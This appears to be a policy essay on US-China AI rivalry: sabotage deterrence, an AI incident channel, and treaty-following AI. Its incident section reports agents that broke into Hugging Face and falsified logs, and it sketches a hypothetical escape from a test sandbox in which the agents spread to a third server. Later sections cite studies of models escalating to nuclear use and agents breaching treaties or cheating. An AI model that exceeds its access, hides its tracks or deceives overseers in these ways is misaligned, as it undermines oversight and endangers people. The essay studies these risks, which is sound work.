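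Alarms would become more reliable as AI advanced. If the rival were near the line 10 percent of the time, two thirds of the alarms would be correct. But by then, after years of false alarms, officials might no longer believe them.

MAIM's best protection against these errors is its escalation ladder. A government can respond to a doubtful warning by asking a question over a hotline or looking more closely, and save sabotage for cases with much better evidence. These steps take time, and the government may not think it has enough.

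### Drawing a line through gradual progress

Hendrycks and Khoja propose deterring *intelligence recursion*, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, where AI systems design their successors. Recursion can widen a small lead, but it is also a plausible way to lose control of the resulting systems, so even a state's allies would have reason to object.

A state could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the salami-slicing problem. Such steps may already have begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If a rival tolerates eight successive increases of 10 percent in the amount of research that AI does on its own, that amount will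 have more than doubled.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably fly more of them if it knew that none would ever be shot down.

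A vague line works in these cases because both governments can see that a large city has lost power or a drone has crossed a border, even if they disagree about how to respond. Automated research takes place inside a company, so foreign officials may not know that anything has changed. The line would be firmer if it referred to something inspectors could check, such as the computing power assigned to AI systems that do research without human approval. Even then, inspectors would struggle to tell such research from other work on the same chips.

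David Abecassis of MIRI argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier line if those projections proved wrong. But ordinary projects would cross an earlier line more often, so states would face more false alarms.

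### Would sabotage change anything?

In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try for dominance.

To judge their argument with numbers, suppose that staying out of the race is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 1.5, and a rival's sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the state if it races. If failure leaves the state no worse off than staying out, racing is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so the threat of sabotage doesn't deter it even though sabotage usually works. If failure leaves the state 0.2 worse off than staying out, racing is worth 0.94 and the threat succeeds. For the threat to succeed, failure must leave the state more than 0.125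 worse off.

Rehman and colleagues are right about mild sabotage, which only sets a project back. They are less clearly right about the destruction of data centres, because the owner would also lose expensive hardware and whatever ordinary services ran on it. MAIM's mildest threats are therefore the most believable but deter least, while a rival is more likely to think that threats severe enough to deter are a bluff.

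Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to be deterred. It would have to spend money and effort on defences instead of research, and it would reveal its intentions by rejecting every request for talks or inspections. The first effect could be substantial, but the second is less certain because a state might also protect its data centres for fear of criminals or of MAIM itself.

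A delay can matter when the race is close. The American lead on hard tasks is about six to nine months, so delaying American projects by six months would remove most or all of it. But the United States could delay Chinese projects in return. If each side set the other back by the same amount, the gap would not change, and both governments would be angrier.

Stealing a leading model would also narrow the gap, and the paper's defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney calls theft arguably a form of maiming. Theft destroys nothing, so it is less likely to start a war, but it gives the follower a more powerful model as well as more security. A government that fears AI falling into the wrong hands is unlikely to want theft to become an accepted part of keeping the peace.

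States could also hide their projects, put them underground or spread them over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be slow and expensive, which seems correct for now. But Mazarr thinks that even today neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. These writers seem to have different aims for an attack in mind. Stopping a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of attacks. Interrupting one giant training run might take very few, but the country could start another elsewhere.

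Better protection for AI projects could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. This is why MAIM's supporters want states to keep their projects vulnerable to each other. According to Delaney, anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race faces the uncomfortable implication that companies should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity.

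American policy is unlikely to preserve the mutual vulnerability that MAIM depends on, whatever MAIM's supporters recommend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with credible commitments to respond through sanctions and diplomatic penalties. It recommends a detailed internal policy, mostly secret, and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher version, in which the United States protects its projects, conceals its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. Company security will probably also reduce the vulnerability, because companies have to keep out criminals and terrorists, and many of the same measures will keep out a foreign government's hackers.

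### When sabotage invites a reply

The state ahead in AI can try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war soon against the risk of domination later, and many leaders in that position would choose to wait.

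Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. But the victim would have to see the sabotage that way too. An American company might regard its next model as a commercial product, and the president might regard an attack on the company as an attack on the country.

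Cloud services run in buildings at physical addresses, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, and banks, businesses and consumers in the region lost digital services. An article from Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, but is less definite about whether Iran meant to hit the one in Bahrain.

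The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are easy to damage and that attacking them is no longer unthinkable. However, Iran was already at war, the Emirates have no nuclear weapons, and these sites served ordinary customers. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether China would bomb an American training project in peacetime.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and attacks on AI projects might then begin as part of a war that had started for other reasons. Delaney likewise thinks strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once fighting over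 Taiwan had begun.

### Preventing is harder than retaliating

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear standoff was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. He and his RAND colleagues predicted that both governments would study each other's AI with near paranoia, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

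Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They say MAIM is about preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. It does not require a state to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who carried out the sabotage. Its goal is also more modest than that of nuclear deterrence, because it has to last only some years, until states can replace it with something they can verify.

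This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects MAIM simply because it differs from the nuclear case, but it doesn't address Mazarr's main worry, which is timing. A government that plans to retaliate can wait until the missiles land and it knows for certain what happened, while one that plans to prevent a threat has to act before the danger is proven. It also risks losing its chance, since a rival that reaches superintelligence early could use it to block the attack. Iran is not a reassuring comparison either, because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

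Anonymous sabotage can still make AI projects look like a bad investment. But an attacker who stays anonymous can't tell the victim what to stop doing, or credibly promise that the attacks will end if the victim complies. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to communicate which AI activities the attacker won't tolerate, and for that the victim has to know who the attacker is.

Much of the dispute is about how fast AI will advance. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, there may never be a moment that justifies an attack, and a rival could usually catch up instead. If superintelligence arrived within days, as Abecassis fears, a rival would have reason to attack but no time to do so. MAIM makes the most sense if a decisive lead takes months or a few years to develop, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is the likely case. They may be right, but a government would have to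 commit to the policy before it knew whether they were.

### When deterrence helps an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to a treaty. States are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and a government whose projects might be sabotaged has a reason to let inspectors show that those projects are harmless. Delaney adds that a standoff based on MAIM would depend on verification to last, because a state that suspected its rival of running a secret project would want to start its own.

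The threat of sabotage could keep a state in an agreement it would otherwise leave. In the earlier model of an agreement between two equal powers, suppose winning a race is worth 2.5 times as much as the agreement and carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. For a state with an even chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 1.13 times as much as keeping it, so the state leaves. If its rival could disrupt the forbidden project and halve its chance of winning, leaving would be worth only about 0.56 times as much, so the state would stay.

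The threat of sabotage can deter a state from breaking the agreement only if the state is safe from attack while it complies. If sabotage is likely either way, the state gains nothing by complying. Mazarr's proposal that states promise not to attack each other's AI could provide this assurance if the promise covered every project that passed inspection. It would also help if the two governments judged breaches from the same inspection results. In the example of false alarms, requiring an inspection to confirm the warning before an attack would prevent most of the mistaken attacks.

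Deterrence can temporarily substitute for an agreement. Each state holds back from the most alarming projects because it fears what the other would do. This takes little to set up, and neither government has to admit that it has accepted a limit. But the two may disagree about where the limit is, and neither is guaranteed a share of the gains, which is what a declining power wants. Deterrence between two states also does little about other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

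Preparing for sabotage can also make an agreement harder to reach. A state that wants to be able to disable its rival's data centres has to keep its methods secret, because the rival would repair any weakness it knew about. The state will also be tempted to use inspections to find new weaknesses. The rival will then restrict inspectors or hide its most important work, which leads to worse information and more false alarms. The discovery of a single act of sabotage against a project that was obeying the rules could end the agreement.

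Resilience, which Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller favour, avoids some of this because a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. But it also makes sabotage less effective. A state that makes its AI hard to disrupt cannot also reassure a rival that the rival could disrupt it if necessary. Protecting nuclear forces and command networks is easier to reconcile with an agreement than protecting AI projects, because it gives a weaker power less to fear without helping the leading power break the rules unpunished.

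A treaty is unlikely to allow one nuclear power to attack facilities on the other's soil. Its penalties for a confirmed breach would more plausibly be sanctions, the loss of shared benefits, and the other side's freedom to drop its own limits. Both governments would know that sabotage was still possible, whether or not the treaty mentioned it.

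## Handling incidents and crises

Even if two governments promise never to sabotage each other's AI, they could still face something that looks like sabotage. An AI *agent*, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, may break into a foreign network that nobody told it to enter. If the victim traces the intrusion to its rival's territory, mistakes it for an attack and retaliates, the two countries could end up fighting over something neither government ordered.

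### How an accident turns into a crisis

AI agents broke into several outside systems in 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to the American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In October, investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent was seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent said that the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

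None of these cases set two rival states against each other. Hugging Face was an American company and Australia is an American ally, so both had good reason to believe an American explanation. A Chinese ministry would have less reason to believe one. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

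The victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell from its own evidence whether a state ordered it. Network records can show which machines the intruder used, but not who gave the order or whether anyone did. A runaway AI agent uses the same techniques as a military hacker, and a state planning an attack could disguise it as a company's accident.

The government on the other side may not know who was responsible either. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had asked Washington about it, American officials could honestly have answered only "we don't know" for about a week.

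The speed of AI systems makes the uncertainty more dangerous, because hundreds of agents can spread through a network before officials have agreed on the wording of a message. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

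A crisis can also start with a mistake by the victim's own AI. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN report of such a mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

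CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. If the account is right, a human check prevented the boarding, but only after the operation had begun. Without that check, a boarding party could have fought a Chinese crew because of false information generated by a chatbot.

### What the Cold War tools did

The United States and the Soviet Union built several tools for such situations, each for a different kind of misunderstanding.

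During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It carried typed messages instead of voices, which gave each leader time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and American aircraft flew towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war.

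**Duties after an accident.** A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. This is perhaps the closest precedent for an escaped AI agent, because it required states both to warn each other and to try to stop the danger.

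**Rules for ships.** The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement was meant to stop American and Soviet crews from harassing each other. It forbade them to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and gave captains signals to explain what they were doing. Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so the two governments could make encounters safer without first settling their naval rivalry.

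From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, including the launch area and the planned area of impact. A radar crew that detected a missile could then check it against the notice, but only if the notice had reached them. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket whose launch Norway had announced weeks earlier. The radar operators had not heard about it, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

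**Risk reduction centres.** In 1988 Washington and Moscow opened permanently staffed offices to exchange notifications in standard formats. Their staff handled thousands of routine messages, whether or not the two leaders wanted to talk. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well. Specialist teams exchanged technical data, and senior White House and Kremlin officials had a separate telephone line. The Obama administration used the centres in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow denied responsibility, so the warning did not bring the two sides to agree on the facts.

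An arrangement for AI needs most of these functions. A presidential hotline is poorly suited to comparing technical details such as server addresses, so engineers on both sides need their own channel. Leaders still need the hotline, because engineers cannot order a fleet to turn around.

### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had direct lines since the 1990s, but Beijing has often left them unanswered in crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent about twelve hours trying to get a response.

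In August 2022 China cancelled several series of military talks with the United States to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At a summit that November, the two governments agreed to restore military contacts.

Better equipment would not solve three problems with crisis communication between the United States and China. Chinese officials have sometimes withheld contact as a punishment. They have also complained that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which they want to discourage. And a Chinese officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything until the Party leadership has settled its position.

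AI incidents could be easier to discuss, because either country's companies may cause them and either country may need the other's help to stop them. A standing instruction that let duty officers acknowledge messages and forward technical details without political approval would also help, because the sender would at least know that someone had read the message.

There are some signs of improvement. China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test in September 2024. At the September 2026 summit the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Chinese statement gave few details.

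### What Washington and Beijing have set up

The United States and China have agreed to create an *incident channel*, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They have also begun a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announced both late on 25 September 2026, and China did so the next day.

The official U.S. and Chinese texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical apart from the American use of "SI". In both, the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. This gives the channel a firmer basis than the understanding on human control of military AI, which appears in no joint text. But neither text defines an incident or specifies how quickly a government should report one.

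The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says the trade teams agreed to set it up under their existing consultation mechanism when they met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and held a first session during those talks.

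Huxiu suggests that the cargo ship incident prompted the agreement, but this is only an inference from the dates. CNN published its report on 18 September, and the talks opened two days later. The Hungarian outlet Infostart reports in *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) that the two sides had already discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reached the level of national security.

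In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned protocols for uncontrollable agents and for private groups gaining cyber or biological weapons capabilities.

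Officials deferred the details of the channel to the Shenzhen summit. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met there, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The leaders discussed AI at the summit, but later accounts did not include those details.

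The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed another session of the dialogue for 27 November. By early December there was no public sign that the channel had carried a message, and neither government had publicly said what should trigger one. Governments may keep operating details secret, so the channel could be further along than it looks. But AI companies also need to be told the threshold so they know what to report.

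Placing the channel under the trade talks has some advantages. Bessent and He meet often and can reach their leaders. The dialogue has also continued despite trade friction so far. Huxiu notes that China went ahead with the September talks even though American agencies had earlier that month accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

However, a treasury secretary does not command ships or cyber units, and a trade dispute could stop the meetings. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The planned military memorandum could fill part of the gap if officers on that line also received AI alerts. The two governments should also agree to keep the incident desks working if the trade talks break down.

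### What should trigger a message

If governments reported every malfunction, the desks would get more messages than they could handle. According to Huxiu, CLTR, a British research organisation, had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If one in a hundred were serious enough for an urgent message, the desks would handle about three a month, enough to keep the staff in practice.

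Analysts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wanted the most dangerous cases to reach leaders quickly.

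| Proposed trigger | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country (Triolo) | Gives warning before any damage | Covers many trivial cases |
| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm, such as shutting down a hospital (Chan) | Keeps the number of messages low | The warning may come after the victim has begun to respond |
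| An incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, in which case the leaders should speak (Sisson) | Brings in people who can restrain the armed forces | The victim may not want to reveal what the intruder reached |

These thresholds could be combined. Technical staff could exchange routine reports of unauthorised access, while serious harm, or an agent that its developer cannot stop, would require an urgent message. Anything involving nuclear command would also go to the leaders. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. A stolen model probably should not count, because the two governments already argue about theft in other forums, and a channel full of accusations would be less useful in an emergency.

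According to Huxiu, the United States and China have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and Beijing does not want Washington to define the term alone. They could avoid this dispute by letting either side send a query whenever an incident meets its own threshold and requiring the other to acknowledge it. Neither side would then have to accept the other's definition before answering.

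### A workable procedure

An incident procedure has to begin inside each country. It could have six parts:

1. **Domestic reporting.** Companies tell their own government when an agent enters an outside system or escapes a test. Triolo says both countries would need such a requirement before a channel could work. Companies will hesitate if a report leads straight to a fine or bad publicity. Chan told the news agency AFP, in a report that Khaleej Times carried, that Chinese laboratories are scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation, so a government may need to reduce penalties for prompt reports.
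2. **A notification threshold.** The government compares the report with the agreed triggers. If it is unsure, it sends a provisional warning and withdraws it later if necessary.
3. **Technical contacts.** Each side keeps engineers on duty who can read server logs and reach the main AI developers and cloud companies at any hour. Triolo suggests basing them in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.
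4. **A first message.** It states what happened, when it happened and which machines were involved. It separates what the sender knows from what it suspects, and gives the time of the next message. It should not wait for a full explanation.
5. **Evidence for attribution.** The country where the agents came from supplies account records, test instructions and the time at which it shut them down. The victim checks these against its own records.
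6. **A stand-down.** Each side lists the emergency measures it has taken, such as military alerts or blocked networks, and they reverse those measures in an agreed order. They leave compensation and blame for later.

The first message alone cannot prove innocence, because an attacker would also claim that it was an accident. Evidence that the victim can check is more valuable, but server logs may expose a company's methods, and a victim that explains how it noticed an intruder helps later intruders avoid detection. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect such information. The governments could start with server addresses and times, which reveal fairly little, and exchange more only if those do not match.

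### One incident, hour by hour

Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. The following hypothetical incident begins with an American company testing its agents' hacking skills in what should be a sealed environment.

- **Hour 0.** A faulty setting gives the agents access to the internet. Looking for information that would help them pass the test, they enter the network of an electricity company in a Chinese port city.
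- **Hour 2.** The electricity company finds intruders in the software that controls its substations and disconnects several of them as a precaution. A hospital and a naval base lose power. The defenders caused the blackout, but from outside it looks like the result of an attack.
- **Hour 3.** Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. American warships are exercising nearby, and the base commander asks to put his forces on alert.
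- **Hour 4.** China's incident desk sends the server addresses and times, and asks whether the United States recognises the activity and can stop it. It does not mention the base. The American desk acknowledges the message within ten minutes, says that it does not yet know the answer, and promises an update by hour 6.
- **Hour 5.** The American desk passes the addresses to cloud companies and AI developers. An official wants to reply that no American agency is involved. The desk refuses to send this until someone has checked, because a false denial would discredit every later message.
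- **Hour 6.** The promised update says that the search continues. It contains little news, but it arrives on time.
- **Hour 7.** The AI company recognises one of its tests and shuts it down. The American desk sends the company's name, the accounts involved and the exact time of the shutdown.
- **Hour 8.** Chinese engineers see most of the traffic end at that time. Some continues from a server in a third country, where the agents had copied their tools. Because the American message claimed only that the known accounts were closed, it remains true. The two desks ask the third country to disconnect the server.
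- **Hour 10.** The remaining traffic stops. The presidents speak by telephone, since the incident affected a military base. The American ships move their exercise farther away, and the base returns to normal alert.
- **Hour 24.** Both desks confirm that the emergency measures are over. They set a date for exchanging fuller logs and discussing who should pay for the damage.

The shutdown at hour 7 is the most useful evidence. Suppose Chinese analysts initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. They expect an announced shutdown to end most of the traffic on time in 80 percent of accidents but in only 20 percent of attacks, because an attacker would not want to lose its access. When most of the traffic stops on time, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 10 percent. If the traffic had continued, the estimate would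 have risen to about 63 percent. A government should therefore announce a shutdown only when it is confident the shutdown has worked.

The example probably understates how long a company would take to find its own agents. OpenAI needed a week to do so after the Hugging Face attack had ended. If the American search had failed, Washington could have ordered all its major AI developers to suspend internet access for their agents for a few hours. China could then have checked whether the intrusion stopped, even before anyone knew which company was responsible. Such an order would be expensive, so the governments would need to decide in advance which companies it covered and who could give it.

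The timeline also assumes that American intelligence was not already inside the same electricity network. If it was, Chinese engineers might find its code while searching for the agents, and an honest account of the accident would look like a cover story. A line between incident desks cannot remove that problem, so both governments have another reason to keep their spies out of systems where a mistake could be taken for preparation for war.

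### What happens when AI gives the advice

Officials in such a crisis would probably also use AI systems to summarise reports and suggest responses. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, and the results are a reason for caution.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same language model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

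All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even in the calm scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and governments would be unlikely to use it as an adviser. All these models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

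Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

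At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to concede or surrender. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way.

Payne also included accidents, which made some actions more violent than the ones the model had chosen. They happened in 18 of the 21 games. The opponent saw only the resulting action and couldn't tell what the model had chosen. It was in a similar position to the Chinese electricity company, except that Payne's players had no engineers who could compare logs.

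Deadlines strongly affected one model, GPT-5.2. It was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. In games that it knew would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply as that turn approached and won three quarters of them. A model that looks safe in a test without a deadline could therefore behave very differently after an ultimatum.

The experiments show that models can recommend extreme escalation in some simulated crises, and that a small change in the situation can alter their behaviour. The experiments do not measure how likely a government is to use nuclear weapons. The models had no citizens to protect or generals to persuade, and their only information about the crisis came from a written prompt. Twenty-one games with the same rules are also a narrow sample. Real leaders have gone through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons.

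Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of experts. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices, but the models were more aggressive in some versions of the scenario and reacted differently when it changed. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. A model that does not account for such differences would poorly predict how a particular foreign leader will respond.

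During a crisis, a realistic danger is that a tired official accepts an AI's confident recommendation because there is little time to question it. After a cyber intrusion, AI can help trace server addresses and translate messages, since people can check the results. Before a government lets an AI system recommend a military response, it should test the system on intrusions known to be accidents, with and without a deadline, and count how often the system advises retaliation.

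## Letting AI systems negotiate, commit and enforce

Governments could let AI systems negotiate a treaty, carry it out or punish whoever breaks it, rather than only advise the officials who make the decisions. AI can shift power quickly, which worsens the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, but it might also help solve that problem. A government cannot show a rival what its next president will want, but it could show the rival a program that could keep following the same rules after everyone who signed the deal has left office.

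States could hand AI systems more or less control. At the low end, an AI would obey its own state but refuse to break a treaty. With more control, AI delegates would bargain for their states. At the high end, a jointly built AI would have enough power to punish either side.

### AI that refuses to break a treaty

*Treaty-following AI* carries out its state's orders unless they would breach a specified treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) adapts the idea from law-following AI, which carries out orders unless they would break domestic law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) credits Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues with introducing the concept of law-following AI.

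Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about AI "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Such an agent might break a treaty whenever it judged that doing so would benefit its government, even without orders. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the violation, and would probably assume it had. A government that intended to comply would then struggle to prove it.

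Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

A treaty-following agent could check its own conduct in five steps:

1. Before it accepts a goal or acts, it looks for treaty provisions that the action might breach.
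2. It works out the plausible readings of each provision.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of a tribunal that the parties have set up.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach and compares this with an agreed limit.
5. If the chance is too high, it refuses, and may suggest another way to reach the goal.

If the limit in the fourth step allows each action a 5 percent risk of breach, an agent that takes 20 independent actions at that limit has a 64 percent chance of committing at least one breach. A state with thousands of agents would almost certainly commit some, so the parties would need a routine way to correct small breaches before they started to look like bad faith.

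### Whose reading of the treaty?

By default, an agent would interpret a treaty under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require reading it in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has said that it considers the convention a statement of customary law.

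Two agents could follow these rules and still disagree about what a treaty means. Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the best reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would choose, from a merely defensible one, which a government's own lawyer might prefer. They doubt that a state would deploy an agent that ignored the state's interests when choosing between defensible readings.

A treaty might forbid AI agents to "interfere with" nuclear command networks. An American agent might conclude that copying messages from a Chinese network is not interference, while a Chinese agent concludes that it is. If the American agent copied the messages, it would be obeying the treaty as it understood it, but Beijing would see a violation.

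The parties can reduce such disputes by defining their terms and naming a tribunal to settle the rest. AI agents can consult a much longer agreement than a human official could, so negotiators could write separate rules for individual military bases or submarine cables and close likely loopholes. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before any real dispute arose, and the agents could apply those rulings.

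But a longer treaty takes longer to negotiate and contains more to argue about. A tribunal might also drift from what the governments intended, and one of them might leave as a result. The United States and China would each want a say in choosing the judges, which could bring back the deadlock of a mutual veto.

False records of how states have applied the treaty could also mislead an agent. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 percent of the time. Treaty-following agents would be safer if they relied only on records that both governments had authenticated.

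### How a rival would know

A rival needs to know that the approved model complies with the treaty, that the state is using that model, and that the state has no other models without the restriction.

Both governments could test the model on hundreds of difficult cases. Inspectors could then check that the weights running in a data centre matched the approved version. A server certified by both sides could audit a random sample of the agents' decisions, and checks built into the chips might eventually help. None of these measures would reveal an unrestricted model in an undeclared data centre.

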